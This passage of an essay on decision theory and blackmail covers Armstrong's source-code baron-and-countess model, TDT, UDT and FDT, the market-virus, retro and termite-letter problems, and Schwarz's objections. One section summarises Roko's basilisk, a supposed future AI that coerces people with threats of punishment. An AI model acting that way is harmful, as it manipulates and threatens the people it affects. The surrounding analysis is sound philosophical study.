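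The baron's own loss from disclosure does not affect this result. Armstrong remarks that the baron could equally vow to reveal the affair, sell his children into slavery and burn down his palace, because he won't have to do any of it once the countess pays. The model also doesn't limit the price to 10, since she would pay 99 to avoid losing 100.

All of this assumes that the baron can bind himself and that the countess believes him. One reader complained that Armstrong had assumed away most of the difficulty, since it is extremely hard to commit credibly to something you would clearly rather not do. The complaint is fair for human blackmailers, and Schelling's essay is largely about how people make such commitments credible. Armstrong's answer for artificial agents is to let them exchange source code. If the countess can read the baron's program, she can see what he will do if she refuses,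 so he doesn't need a deposit or bloodshot eyes to convince her.

### The two programs

At the end of the post, Armstrong sketches a program for each of them. The baron's program takes the countess's source code as its input and has three steps:

1. Check from her code whether she would accept his behaviour as a fixed fact.
2. If so, take each of the four tactics in turn, run her program on the supposition that he has adopted it, and note his payoff.
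3. Choose the tactic with the highest payoff.

The countess's program takes two inputs, the baron's source code and whatever else she knows about the world:

1. If what she knows reveals his tactic, accept that tactic as fixed.
2. If it doesn't, run his program until it returns a tactic, and accept that one as fixed.
3. Compare paying with refusing, given his tactic, and choose the better.

Suppose the countess starts out knowing only the baron's code. Her program begins to run his. His program then runs hers four times, each time specifying which tactic to assume. Those four runs don't need to run his program again, so they go straight to the comparison and return "refuse", "refuse", "refuse" and "pay". His program picks blackmail. Hers takes that choice as given and returns "pay". The regress never starts because one of the two programs reaches a point where it takes the other player's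 choice as given instead of calculating it.

The countess and the baron both predict correctly. She can see that he chose blackmail because his simulation of her paid. She still pays, because step 3 compares only what happens to her after his tactic is settled.

Armstrong notes that the programs are incomplete. They are suited to playing each other, but may do badly or run forever against other opponents. For example, the baron's first step is to check the countess, but his program has no instruction for what to do if she fails the check.

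### Superior epistemic vantage

Yudkowsky calls the baron's position a "superior epistemic vantage" ("epistemic" means relating to knowledge). The baron picks a tactic by working out how the countess will respond, and he correctly expects her to treat it as a fact she can't influence. Armstrong allows that the countess may have a dozen other options and may daydream about changing the baron's mind, as long as they both know that none of this will affect her decision.

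The predictor in Newcomb's Problem holds the same position over the player as the baron does over the countess. The predictor follows the rule "a million if you take one box, nothing if you take both", and the player cannot answer with a rule of his own, such as "I will take both boxes if that is your policy". He takes the predictor's rule as given and chooses the better of the two options, which wins him the million. The countess reasons the same way, and this leads her to pay the baron. Success in Newcomb's Problem is therefore no evidence that an agent would resist blackmail.

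A third person can protect the countess by threatening the baron. Armstrong imagines that she has a brother, the Archduke of Respectability, who threatens to shoot the baron if he adopts either the blackmail tactic or the blabbermouth one. That leaves the baron only the two tactics under which he keeps quiet when she refuses, so she keeps her 10. One commenter thought the archduke need only promise to shoot the baron if the affair comes out, as long as the countess also knows of the promise. If she didn't know, she would pay, the baron would stay silent, and the archduke would have no occasion to shoot anyone.

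Two agents cannot both hold a superior vantage over each other. If the baron holds it, he correctly expects the countess to treat his tactic as fixed. If she also held it, she would choose her tactic based on how he would respond, so she would not be treating his as fixed and his expectation would be false. Armstrong first argued for this using infinite loops. If each program searches through its tactics by running the other, and neither accepts a tactic supplied as an assumption, every call starts another and neither program finishes. He replaced this argument because it rules out only certain naive programs, while the contradiction between the two expectations holds for any pair.

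The payoffs don't determine which of them has the advantage. Revealing the affair would embarrass both equally, so the countess could demand 10 from the baron and threaten to confess if he refused. By the same calculation with the roles exchanged, he would pay her. Another reader imagined them taking turns, passing the same money back and forth forever, and asked what ideally rational players would do. The model gives the baron the advantage by allowing him four tactics and her two, and by writing "accept as fixed" into her program but not his.

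Armstrong and Yudkowsky disagreed mainly about whether a countess in the inferior position could escape it. Armstrong had argued that she could not, because if she were able to stop treating the baron's tactic as fixed, she had never really treated it as fixed. Yudkowsky replied in a comment that the workshop had reached no such conclusion. A baron can blackmail a countess whose program is a certain fixed equation, but it doesn't follow that every countess must run that equation. She could decide not to pay, whatever the baron did.

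Someone else objected to the word "epistemic", arguing that the countess knows as much as the baron and merely has a defective way of deciding. Armstrong answered that nobody yet had a decision algorithm that reliably refused threats, so "defective" would have to describe every algorithm people could design at the time.

### Does it matter who commits first?

The first commenter under *The Blackmail Equation* asked what stops the countess from committing in advance never to respond to blackmail. The next commenter answered, much as Schelling had, that whoever commits first wins, so her commitment helps only if the baron knows about it before he makes his threat. If all commitments are public, she and the baron cannot both commit, and a threat shows that she never did.

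Another commenter objected to the word "first", because a program's source code already settles what it will do in every situation, including those it has never considered. The program may discover or announce part of its strategy later, but doing so doesn't change the strategy. On this view, a countess whose code leads her to refuse was always going to refuse, even if she first thinks about blackmail when the baron's letter arrives. She needs a way for him to find this out, and the exchange of source code provides one.

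One participant objected that people do change. Somebody might lose his nerve, for example, because a situation arises before he has made up his mind, though five minutes later he would have gone through with his plan. A program can change too, by editing its own file and running the new version. The baron might rewrite himself into a machine that exposes every countess who refuses, and delete all trace of what he was before.

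The reply was that the original program decided to make the edit. If the baron rewrote himself because he foresaw that the countess would give in to the new version, then her giving in caused her trouble, just as it would have without the edit. A wise countess would refuse the edited baron for the same reason she would refuse the original. The original baron would foresee this and leave his code alone. The same commenter's general advice, to do now whatever one wishes one had been committed to doing, matches Yudkowsky's aim for TDT. A target already holding the letter should therefore refuse.

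The baron can use the same argument, though. If no countess's code comes first, neither does any baron's, and a baron may have been, from the moment he existed, a program that exposes anyone who refuses. He can also wish that he had always been one, and act accordingly. The contest then can't be settled by who commits first, and the argument offers no other way to settle it. Yudkowsky had left the same question open when Wei Dai asked about programs submitted to a tournament. One of Armstrong's readers expected an arms race, in which the countess vows to publish the affair herself if the baron threatens her, he vows to threaten her regardless, and they continue until someone backs down or both are miserable. Such contests between agents with equal power to commit need a model in which neither side starts with an advantage.

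A commenter pointed to an older precedent for refusing, Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons*, which discusses people who always fulfil their threats and people who always ignore them. In the book, a threat is a declaration that one will do something bad for both parties unless the other complies. According to the commenter, Parfit favours ignoring threats and keeping promises when people can see each other's dispositions.

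### A countess who refuses

Trying Yudkowsky's suggestion on the programs requires changing only the countess's answer to the blackmail tactic, because she already refuses in response to the other three. If the baron runs the modified program on each of the four tactics, his payoffs are as follows:

| Baron's tactic | His payoff against the original countess | His payoff against the refusing countess |
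|---|---|---|
| "Anti-blackmail" | 0 | 0 |
| "Blabbermouth" | −100 | −100 |
| "Not-a-word" | 0 | 0 |
| "Blackmail" | 10 | −100 |

Blackmail was the baron's best tactic and is now one of his two worst. His search ends in a tie between "anti-blackmail" and "not-a-word", and under both he stays silent when the countess refuses. Each of them gets 0, and she has saved 10 by changing one of her four answers, without a vow or a brother.

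Whether TDT recommends this change depends on her causal diagram. If it has an arrow from the output of her computation to the baron's choice of tactic, the output "pay" leads to blackmail and a loss of 10, while "refuse" leads to silence and no loss, so she refuses. If she instead counts his tactic as part of the "rest of universe" that the formula holds fixed, refusing loses her 100, so under the same formula she pays. The hitchhiker faces the same difficulty at the cash machine, but here the baron has an interest in which diagram she uses.

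The arrow is correct for the baron that Armstrong programmed, who finds his tactic by running the countess's code, but wrong for a baron who would blackmail her whatever her code contained. When she refuses that second baron, he reveals the affair and they both lose 100.

A countess who cannot tell the two kinds of baron apart can still compare always paying with always refusing. Let *f* be the share of stubborn barons, who blackmail her whatever her policy. If she always pays, every baron blackmails her and she loses 10. If she always refuses, only the stubborn barons blackmail her, and she loses 100*f* on average. Refusing is better as long as *f* is below one tenth. A larger demand strengthens the case for refusal. If the baron demands 50 instead of 10, refusing is better as long as *f* is below one half.

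If she can read the baron's code, she might do better still by paying the stubborn barons and refusing the rest. Her average loss is then only 10*f*. But an ordinary baron who learned of this policy would gain by turning himself into a stubborn one. To prevent this, the commenter who first asked about the countess's vow proposed paying only those blackmailers who would threaten even a known refuser and whom nobody had deliberately made that way. Someone objected that this description fits any normal blackmailer. The commenter replied that normal blackmailers mostly leave people alone if they know they won't get paid. But the countess would still have to know why the baron's code is as it is, and she may not be able to learn that by reading it.

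The baron's program also has a gap. Read literally, the program has him compare tactics only if the countess would accept his behaviour as fixed, and a countess who refuses on principle arguably would not. Yudkowsky commented that if the baron ends up in an infinite loop, that is not really her problem. This is true if a baron who fails to reach a decision does nothing, but not if he reveals the affair by default.

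Yudkowsky thought the most likely resolution was to "respond to offers, not to threats", and said he had told the workshop this. Another participant in the discussion thought this was already an algorithm, at least for rational agents who know everything about each other, but admitted that he probably couldn't adapt it to situations with real uncertainty. The rule also requires a way to tell an offer from a threat, but the baron's terms, silence if she pays and disclosure if she doesn't, have the same form as the grocer's.

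### Roko's basilisk

According to LessWrong's *Roko's basilisk*, a LessWrong user called Roko argued in July 2010 that a future superintelligent AI, even a benevolent one, might punish people who had known about risks to humanity's survival but had not given all their disposable income to reducing them. The threat of punishment would make people give more. Roko concluded that nobody should build such an AI.

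The AI plays the baron in this story. It would have to be committed to a punishment that could no longer affect the donations, and its targets would have to know its code well enough to foresee this and treat its policy as fixed. Most critics attacked the commitment, arguing that once the AI exists, punishing people for their past decisions only wastes resources. In 2014 Yudkowsky agreed that this objection is decisive under CDT, but conceded that theories which support cooperation in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma call it into question. He put more weight on what the targets would have to know. The AI would rather have people believe the threat than spend anything on carrying it out, so they would need very strong knowledge of the AI to rule out a bluff. He wrote that nobody on Earth knew enough to become a victim of such blackmail, even by trying.

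Yudkowsky deleted Roko's post and banned the topic for several years because he feared that some variant of the idea might work. In an angry comment at the time, he wrote that one should obviously "engage in all positive acausal trades and ignore all attempts at acausal blackmail". "Acausal" means that the parties influence each other only through their predictions. He added that proving this would take a more developed version of TDT. According to LessWrong, nobody has formally defined a blackmail-free equilibrium or formally shown that any logical decision theory recommends giving in to blackmail.

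## The market virus: threats from an accurate predictor

The baron and the countess could each treat the other's choice as depending on their own, and nothing in their payoffs showed which of them was right. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes a threat in which it is clear whose choice depends on whose. An artificial agent has made a fortune on the stock market. A researcher known for her honesty and for predicting how such systems behave obtains its source code. She has written a virus that would crash the market and cost her and the agent at least $150 million each. If she releases it, it will lie dormant for a day, and she will send the agent proof of the release and a demand for $100 million. Only that payment from the agent can stop the virus. She is very averse to risk, so she will release it only if she is quite sure that the agent will pay.

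Soares and Fallenstein call this Counterfactual Blackmail and assume, for simplicity, that the researcher predicts perfectly. Whether she would carry out her threat doesn't matter, because the virus does that without her. Unlike the baron, she doesn't choose among tactics. She releases the virus if she predicts payment and otherwise does nothing, so her decision depends only on the agent's choice, which is the condition Yudkowsky set for TDT to work. A theory that can't justify refusing her is unlikely to justify refusing any other extortionist.

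Causal and evidential agents that see the virus running both pay $100 million to avoid losing $150 million. The researcher can predict this from their code, so she releases the virus and collects. If an agent's code led it to refuse, she would not release the virus, and the agent would lose nothing. Before the researcher has its code, a causal agent would therefore pay for a way to bind itself to refuse. If it were designing another agent to deal with her, it would design one that refused.

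### Choosing a policy instead of an act

Soares and Fallenstein propose that the agent should choose a policy, which is a rule that assigns an action to every possible observation. Here the agent will observe either the virus or nothing, and only its response to the virus matters, so it has two policies to compare. If its policy is to pay, the researcher releases the virus and the agent loses $100 million, whereas it loses nothing if its policy is to refuse. It therefore adopts the policy of refusing, and refuses if it ever sees the virus.

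They argue that an agent can't lose by comparing policies, because one available policy is to respond to each observation with whatever looks best at that point. The agent can therefore still behave like an ordinary agent where that is best, whereas an agent that always waits for the observation can't follow any of the other policies. Success here means the average result calculated before anything has happened, a measure not everyone accepts. Schwarz, for example, argues in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018) that someone actually facing such a threat should pay.

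The idea of choosing among overall policies is older than TDT. The philosopher David Gauthier argued for it in 1994, and Christopher Meacham proposed a similar decision rule in 2010. In the LessWrong community, the idea became the basis of updateless decision theory (UDT), which is called updateless because the agent chooses its policy without first updating its probabilities on what it has seen.

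Counterfactual mugging, devised by LessWrong contributor Vladimir Nesov, is the puzzle that most clearly shows what this adds to TDT. It is the coin-toss problem that Yudkowsky left unsolved in 2009. An honest predictor tosses a fair coin and asks an agent for $1,000 if it comes up heads. If it comes up tails, the predictor gives the agent $1,000,000, but only if it predicted that the agent would have paid after heads. The agent must decide whether to pay after the coin has come up heads.

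Before the toss, being someone who pays is worth ½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $1,000 = $499,500, and being someone who refuses is worth nothing. But by the time the predictor asks, the agent knows that the coin came up heads and that it won't get the million, so paying just loses $1,000. Yudkowsky still thought the answer had to be "yes", because an agent that expected to meet many such problems would rewrite itself to pay. He wanted the agent to decide as if it didn't yet know how the coin had landed, but he could describe this only informally.

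A month later, *Towards a New Decision Theory* supplied a way to do it. Dai writes the puzzle, with smaller amounts of money, as a short computer program that calls the agent's program as a subroutine. The agent starts with $100. After heads it can give the $100 away, and after tails it receives $10,000 if the predictor expects that it would have given after heads. It aims to maximise its average final balance across the two outcomes. If it outputs "give" for the input "heads", it ends with $0 after heads and $10,100 after tails, an average of $5,050. If it outputs "refuse", it ends with $100 either way. It therefore gives, and it never has to set the probability of tails to zero, because learning that the coin came up heads only tells it which input it has received.

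In that first version, the agent still chose one output for the input it received. Dai revised the theory in 2010 so that the agent chooses a whole policy, which matters when copies of an agent see different things and need to coordinate their answers. Yudkowsky and Soares also prefer to state FDT in terms of policies, though their published equation uses single actions.

### Does Timeless Decision Theory refuse?

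TDT, as Yudkowsky published it, doesn't settle what to do about the virus. The formula in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* evaluates each possible output given the "rest of universe", and the answer depends on whether that includes the running virus.

If the agent treats the virus as a fixed fact, the output "pay" costs $100 million and the output "refuse" costs $150 million, so it pays, as a causal agent would. Its diagram still has an arrow from its output to the researcher's prediction, but this makes no difference because the prediction can affect the agent's wealth only through the virus, which the agent holds fixed. The researcher predicts that the agent will pay and therefore releases the virus.

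Now suppose the agent treats the virus as something downstream of its own computation. Its diagram contains this path:

- output of the agent's computation → researcher's prediction → virus → payoff

When the agent sets its output to "refuse" and recalculates everything that depends on it, the prediction changes, so there is no virus and the agent loses nothing. The output "pay" still costs $100 million. The agent therefore refuses, and the researcher, who foresees this, never releases the virus.

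The second approach is how people ordinarily reason about what would have happened, though it may look like wilful blindness. Someone who sees a wet pavement and wonders what would have happened if the sprinkler had been off doesn't hold the wetness fixed. Holding the virus fixed also conflicts with Yudkowsky's own standards. If the researcher never errs, an agent considering refusal has to imagine that she correctly predicted payment and that it doesn't pay, and he had criticised causal agents for imagining contradictions of this kind. He also listed the hitchhiker among the problems TDT solves, and a hitchhiker who holds his rescue fixed doesn't pay. Both points suggest that he meant the agent to recalculate things it has already seen if they depend on its output. A formal algorithm might have settled the matter, but his 2010 paper postponed it and never supplied it. FDT has a separate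 node for the output on each possible input, which settles the matter in favour of refusing.

The agent that refuses is acting on a calculation in which there is no virus, even if it sees one. Soares and Fallenstein make sense of this by noting that, to make her prediction, the researcher has to work out what the agent would do on seeing the virus. The agent should therefore act as if it can't tell whether it is really seeing the virus or is only part of her prediction. If it is part of the prediction, refusing stops the virus from being released.

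Counterfactual mugging is harder for TDT, because no arrow runs from the agent's computation to the coin. Recalculating everything downstream of the output leaves the coin at heads, and after heads the only effect of paying is to lose $1,000. In *Does TDT pay in Counterfactual Mugging?* (2010), a LessWrong user asked for a yes or no. The first person to reply said that TDT is underspecified, that Nesov thought one could set it up by hand to pay, and that others were sceptical. Someone can draw a diagram with extra arrows that make the agent pay, but if they have to know the desired answer first, the theory doesn't produce it. So an agent that follows TDT can refuse the virus without paying the mugger, at least while the researcher never makes mistakes.

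### How accurate the predictor must be

Few threateners are infallible, so suppose the researcher predicts correctly with probability *a*, both for agents that would pay and for agents that would refuse. An agent that would pay faces the virus with probability *a*, so its average loss is 100*a* million dollars. An agent that would refuse faces it only when the researcher wrongly predicts that it will pay, so its average loss is 150(1 − *a*) million dollars. Refusing is better when 150(1 − *a*) is less than 100*a*, which is when *a* is above 0.6.

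| Accuracy of the prediction | Average loss if the agent would pay | Average loss if it would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $50 million | $75 million |
| 60% | $60 million | $60 million |
| 75% | $75 million | $37.5 million |
| 90% | $90 million | $15 million |
| 99% | $99 million | $1.5 million |

More generally, if the threatener demands *D* and threatens damage of *L*, refusing is better when her accuracy is above *L*/(*L* + *D*). For the embarrassing letter, with a demand of $100 and threatened damage equivalent to a $500 loss, the threshold is 83 percent. The threshold approaches 100 percent as the demand shrinks relative to the damage, so refusing a small demand backed by an enormous threat is better only if her predictions are almost always right.

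Yudkowsky and Soares analyze a threat of that kind, which they call Mechanical Blackmail. A blackmailer has information that incriminates both her and the agent, and a program that will publish it at a cost of $1,000,000 to each. Once started, the program stops only if the agent pays $1,000 within 24 hours. In their fallible version, an agent that would pay always receives the threat, and an agent that would refuse receives it only when the blackmailer wrongly expects payment. If she makes that mistake 0.09 percent of the time, refusing costs $900 on average and paying costs $1,000, so an agent that follows FDT refuses. It does so even after receiving the threat, when it knows that the blackmailer has made a mistake and that refusing will now cost it $1,000,000.

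With an error rate above 0.1 percent, the same agent pays. (Yudkowsky and Soares give 0.011 percent as an example of such a rate, but refusing would then cost only $110, so they presumably meant 0.11 percent.) FDT therefore tells an agent to give in to some blackmail, depending on how closely the threats it receives track what it would do.

The threshold of 0.6 assumes that the virus causes a loss of exactly $150 million, although Soares and Fallenstein say "at least", that a dollar is worth the same to the agent however many it has lost, and that paying ends the threat for good. It also assumes that the researcher is equally accurate about both kinds of agent, which needn't be true. Without that last assumption, refusing is better if agents that would refuse meet the virus less than two thirds as often as agents that would pay. A researcher who released the virus without regard to the agent's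 policy would hit both equally often, so paying would lose less money.

The calculation also takes the researcher's behaviour as given, but that behaviour depends on her own incentives. She gains $100 million if the agent pays and loses $150 million if it doesn't, so she profits on average from releasing the virus only if the chance of payment is above 60 percent. That chance depends partly on how common refusal is. Suppose nine in ten agents would refuse and her predictions are 90 percent accurate. Among a hundred agents, she correctly expects payment from nine of the ten that would pay, and wrongly expects it from nine of the ninety that would refuse. Her predictions of payment are therefore right only half the time, and she does better by never releasing the virus. An agent that refuses thus benefits when most others refuse too, even if the researcher sometimes misjudges it.

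The argument for refusing also assumes that the agent uses the error rate as it stood before the virus appeared. An agent that is certain it would refuse, and then sees the virus, can infer that the researcher has made a mistake. If it treats her mistake as a fixed fact, refusing costs it $150 million for certain, and it no longer has a reason to refuse. Her mistake, like the coin toss, is a chance event that doesn't depend on the agent's output, so recalculating whatever is downstream of that output doesn't remove it. An agent can refuse a perfect predictor's virus by the reasoning in TDT alone, but against a fallible predictor it also needs the updateless part of UDT. Like the person who hands over $1,000 after heads, it then accepts a certain loss because its policy would have done well on average.

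### When the threatener has the original code

Soares and Fallenstein devised Retro Blackmail to show that a CDT agent cannot solve this problem by rewriting itself. A defender of CDT might argue that it can, since the agent would want to become one that refuses, so starting with the wrong theory may not matter.

The researcher again has her virus, but this time she has the code the agent started out with. After she obtains it, and before she decides whether to release the virus, the agent has a chance to modify itself so that it will refuse. She knows about this opportunity and takes it into account. In effect, she asks whether an agent with that original code would use the opportunity, and her answer determines whether the virus appears. Since nothing the agent now does can change the old code in her possession, a causal agent treats her answer as fixed. Its losses, in millions of dollars,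 look like this:

| | She predicts that it will modify itself | She predicts that it won't |
|---|---|---|
| Agent modifies itself to refuse | 0 | 150 |
| Agent stays as it is and pays | 0 | 100 |

The causal agent leaves itself unmodified because modifying itself never helps and may cost an extra $50 million. The researcher predicts this and releases the virus, and the agent pays. If the agent is sure that she expects it to stay as it is, it would even pay up to $49 million to stop someone else from installing the modification. It would reason the same way before she had obtained its code, because she will still base her prediction on the original agent, not the modified version.

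The same thing happens in a simpler case, in which a causal agent is about to play a Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy of itself. If it can modify itself before the copying, it makes itself cooperate, because this causes the copy to cooperate too. If it can only modify itself after the copying, it doesn't, even though its goals are the same, because it can no longer affect the copy. A causal agent that can rewrite itself will therefore do well in every such problem that begins after the rewrite and badly in every one that began earlier. Anyone who has its original code can place it in a problem that began earlier.

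Choosing policies isn't enough to fix this. A causal agent that chose policies would refuse in the original story, where its policy causes what the researcher finds in the code, but it would still pay in Retro Blackmail, where its policy has no causal effect on anything she looks at. It lacks the other idea in UDT, which TDT had already introduced, that a computation has the same output wherever it runs. An agent that uses this idea notices that the original program will consider the same modification, for the same reasons, and reach the same conclusion. If it modifies itself, so does the agent that the researcher is imagining, and there is no virus.

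A causal theorist could try to get the same result by having the agent do whatever it would have committed to at the earliest possible moment, before anyone had written its code. This works for Retro Blackmail, because a commitment made that early would have caused the researcher's copy to refuse too. It fails when two programs have no common origin. For example, two species in distant parts of the universe might each build a machine, and the machines might happen to run equivalent programs and meet in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Their choices must match, but no commitment by one machine, however early, could have caused the other to cooperate.

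### The termite letter

Soares and Fallenstein's third problem is also called "blackmail", but the sender doesn't threaten to do anything. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares call XOR Blackmail, a homeowner hears a rumour that termites have infested her house, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and greedy predictor finds out whether the rumour is true, and predicts whether she would pay $1,000 on receiving a certain letter. She then receives the letter, in which he explains that he sends it only if exactly one of two things is true: either there are no termites and she will pay, or there are termites and she won't. ("Xor" means "one or the other but not both".)

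| | No termites | Termites |
|---|---|---|
| She would pay | letter comes, she loses $1,000 | no letter, she loses $1,000,000 |
| She would refuse | no letter, she loses nothing | letter comes, she loses $1,000,000 |

An evidential agent pays. Given the letter, paying is evidence that the house is sound and refusing is evidence that it is infested, so she compares losing $1,000 with losing $1,000,000. But the table shows that paying never saves her from termites and only adds a $1,000 loss whenever the house is sound. In Soares and Fallenstein's original version, there is a 0.4 percent chance of a real scandal that would cost $150 million, and the sender asks for $100 million. An agent that would pay loses $100.2 million on average, while one that would refuse loses $0.6 million.

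The tickle defense, which might rescue EDT from the chewing-gum problem, doesn't help here, because the evidential agent pays even if it already knows its own inclinations perfectly. But it would refuse if it chose its policy before any letter arrived, because at that stage its policy is not evidence about termites.

A causal agent also refuses, since her payment can't remove termites that are already there. She needs no thought of deterrence to reach this decision, so the case gives no support to TDT over CDT. It does show that the reason for refusing the virus can't be that refusal is good news. An FDT agent would explain its refusal differently. Suppose each agent has received the letter, has termites, and is asked what would have happened had it paid. The causal agent answers that the letter would still have come, the house would still have been infested, and she would have lost another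 $1,000, which means the infallible predictor would have made a mistake. The FDT agent answers that the termites would still have been there, but the predictor would not have sent the letter.

Together, the virus and the letter are a useful test of whether a diagram correctly shows what depends on what. In both cases, the agent receives a message because of a prediction about its response. The virus depends on that prediction, so the diagram should let the virus vary with the agent's output. The termites don't, so the diagram should hold them fixed. A theory that let the termites vary with the output would have the agent pay for good news, and one that held the virus fixed would have it pay the researcher.

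### Logical counterfactuals

People who hear these stories can see which facts depend on the agent's choice, but an agent would have to work this out from a description of the world. It would need to know what else would be true if its algorithm returned a different output from the one it actually returns. Statements about what would be true in that case are called logical counterfactuals. Soares and Fallenstein's *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* also calls them counterpossibles, because the supposition is logically impossible and not merely false.

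Their first attempt uses a diagram with a node for the agent's algorithm, as TDT does, except that the agent sets the node to each policy in turn instead of each action. The diagram is hard to construct. An accurate description of the world describes particles, and somebody has to identify which physical processes are running the agent's algorithm. The other party may have written the same algorithm in a different programming language or disguised it. The diagram must also include processes that aren't exact copies. If an opponent does what the agent does 80 percent of the time and the opposite otherwise, the diagram needs an arrow to that opponent and a separate source of chance. It needs arrows, too, to anyone who acts on a rough idea of how the agent will behave, which includes nearly all human threateners, and there is no general rule for drawing these arrows.

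The other attempt does without a diagram. The agent has a complete description of its environment as a program, and of its own algorithm, and it looks for mathematical proofs that connect them. The proofs use Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. The procedure is short:

1. List the possible outcomes from best to worst. For the virus these are 0, −100 and −150.
2. Starting with the best outcome, go through the policies and look for a proof that if the agent's algorithm selects that policy, the outcome follows.
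3. Adopt the first policy for which there is a proof. If there is none for any outcome, adopt the first policy on the list.

Soares and Fallenstein run the proof search on a version of Retro Blackmail in which the agent cannot modify itself. The search begins with the outcome 0 and the policy of paying. There is no proof that paying leads to 0, because the researcher threatens agents that pay. The search then tries refusing. If the agent's algorithm selects "refuse", so does the instance of it that the researcher examines, and she does not release the virus. This argument can be written out as a proof that refusing leads to 0, so the agent refuses. The agent doesn't need to be told where its copies are, because finding them is part of the proof.

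This procedure is precisely defined and refuses at least one kind of extortion, but it has serious limits. No computer could carry it out in general, because it requires knowing whether a proof exists. Soares and Fallenstein defend this by saying that they are defining the best policy, not writing a practical program. A worse limit is that the procedure needs proofs of definite outcomes, which a researcher who is right 90 percent of the time doesn't provide. The axioms may also be too weak to yield the proof if the threatener is searching for proofs about what the agent will do.

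Another problem is that in standard logic, "if X, then Y" is true whenever X is false. Suppose a program always outputs "low", which is worth 1, when "medium" would have been worth 2 and "high" 3. One can prove that the program doesn't output "medium", and therefore that if it did, the outcome would be worth 3, or any other amount. The search may then pick "medium" as the program's best option.

The trouble doesn't arise when the program under study is the search procedure itself. If the procedure could prove that it would never select some policy, it could also prove that this policy leads to the best outcome. It would then select the policy, contradicting the first proof. So if the axioms are consistent, no such proof exists. But this trick depends on self-reference, and it leaves open what it means to ask what a simpler program "would have" achieved. Replacing proofs with probabilities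 doesn't obviously help. The agent would need to condition on its algorithm returning an output it doesn't return, and if that event has probability zero, the conditional probability is undefined.

The procedure can also lose to an opponent who understands it only vaguely. In a game that the programmer Vladimir Slepnev described in 2011, a human and an agent that can fully simulate her each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number they wrote in dollars. Otherwise, neither gets anything. The human has heard that the agent is a powerful predictor and expects it to adapt to whatever she writes, so she writes 9. The agent predicts this and writes 1, so she gets $9 and it gets $1.

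Ideally, the agent would reason that she wouldn't have dared to write 9 if it were known to write 5 regardless. Instead, its proof search treats her 9 as a fact about the environment and finds the best reply. Unlike the baron, she didn't need to simulate the agent. So the procedure that holds out against the researcher gives in to a person who makes a greedy demand and relies on the agent to accommodate it.

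Yudkowsky and Soares set the difficulty aside in 2017 by assuming that someone supplies the diagram. They also consider avoiding impossible suppositions by having the agent ask what would happen if it used a different decision procedure, rather than if its own procedure had a different output. But the researcher is predicting the procedure that the agent actually uses. To get the right answer, the agent would have to imagine her predicting as if that procedure behaved like the substitute, which is the same impossible supposition.

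They call learning what depends on an agent's output perhaps the largest open problem for FDT, but consider it more technical than philosophical. Mathematicians reason sensibly about what would follow from conjectures that may be false. And an agent needs a theory only of how other people's predictions would differ if its output were different, not of every impossible supposition.

In the market virus case, the agent's justification for refusing therefore depends on whether the arrow from its output to the researcher's prediction is correct. It is correct if she simulated the agent's code. If she only recalled that rich trading programs usually pay, this particular agent's output may have had very little influence on her prediction, and the agent would need to know how much influence it had before it could tell whether refusing was the better policy.

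## Donald and Stormy: is it rational to refuse once threatened?

Suppose the agent does know how much influence it had, finds that refusing is the better policy, and receives the threat anyway because the threatener made a rare mistake. Under FDT, it refuses and takes the loss. Schwarz thinks this is plainly the wrong choice, and *On Functional Decision Theory* opens with a case that isolates the disagreement. Donald has committed an indiscretion, and Stormy, who has found out, is considering blackmailing him. If she does and he refuses, he exposes her as a blackmailer, and his secret comes out too. Donald would most like Stormy to leave him alone, but if she threatens him, he would rather pay than have the story come out. Stormy would most like to have his money, but she would rather leave him alone than be exposed.

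Stormy doesn't have to bind herself to anything, because the damage follows directly from Donald's refusal. Under CDT, Donald compares the two outcomes he can still bring about and pays. Stormy foresees this and blackmails him. Under FDT, he asks what would happen if his decision procedure returned "refuse" in this situation. Stormy would probably have foreseen that and not blackmailed him, so he refuses. Schwarz agrees that a Donald who is known to refuse is better off. Decision theorists have traditionally said that being irrational is an advantage in such cases, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that refusing is rational.

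### One dollar against ruin

Schwarz then reduces the demand to a single payment of $1 to protect a secret that would ruin you, and writes, "Of course you should pay!" An FDT agent refuses because people who refuse are unlikely to receive such demands. Schwarz can't see how that matters to someone who has already received one, since for them "not being blackmailed isn't on the table."

He further stipulates that the blackmailer is an extremely good but imperfect predictor, so a person who would refuse can still face the demand. The target is also certain that he will never be in a similar situation again, so his refusal can't deter anybody. The target has to choose between losing a dollar and being ruined.

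A reader called James objected in 2022 that an FDT agent would pay a fallible blackmailer if the demand were small enough. As in the market virus case, the agent refuses only if the blackmailer's accuracy is above a threshold. If ruin is as bad as losing $100,000, and everyone who would pay receives the demand, the agent refuses to pay $1 only if fewer than one in 100,000 of those who would refuse receive it. Schwarz answered that a blackmailer could be that reliable, and the FDT agent would then choose ruin, so James's correction makes the troubling case rarer but doesn't remove it. Schwarz concedes that calling the choice insane isn't much of an objection, because Yudkowsky and Soares find paying irrational and neither side can prove its judgement from premises the other accepts.

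### With the letter in hand

Yudkowsky and Soares defend refusal with Mechanical Blackmail, in which a program will do $1,000,000 of damage to the agent unless she pays $1,000. When their FDT agent, Fiona, imagines her procedure returning "pay", she almost certainly receives the blackmail letter and avoids the larger loss. When she imagines it returning "refuse", she would lose the million if the letter came, but it almost certainly wouldn't come. So she compares a world in which she pays $1,000 with one in which nobody blackmailed her, and prefers the second.

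Against a perfect predictor, this comparison is accurate, because nobody who would refuse ever receives the letter. One of Schwarz's readers argued for this reason that the situations in which FDT agents do worse are impossible. Schwarz replied that he had fallible predictors in mind, and the comparison is much harder to defend in those cases.

At an error rate of 0.09 percent, refusing still costs less on average, but nine in every 10,000 agents who would refuse receive the letter by mistake. Each of the nine knows that the blackmailer has misjudged her, and could save $999,000 by paying. Refusing looked attractive because it made a letter unlikely, but she knows that she has already received one.

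Yudkowsky and Soares write that if choosing well requires Fiona, letter in hand, to imagine that she was probably never blackmailed, "then so be it". They argue that if it is rational to commit in advance to refusing, as even a causal agent would, it should also be rational to behave predictably as though one had committed. Schwarz can agree that the commitment is rational but deny that this makes it rational to refuse without one. A commitment made beforehand reduces the chance that a letter will come, but refusing afterwards does nothing about a letter that has already arrived.

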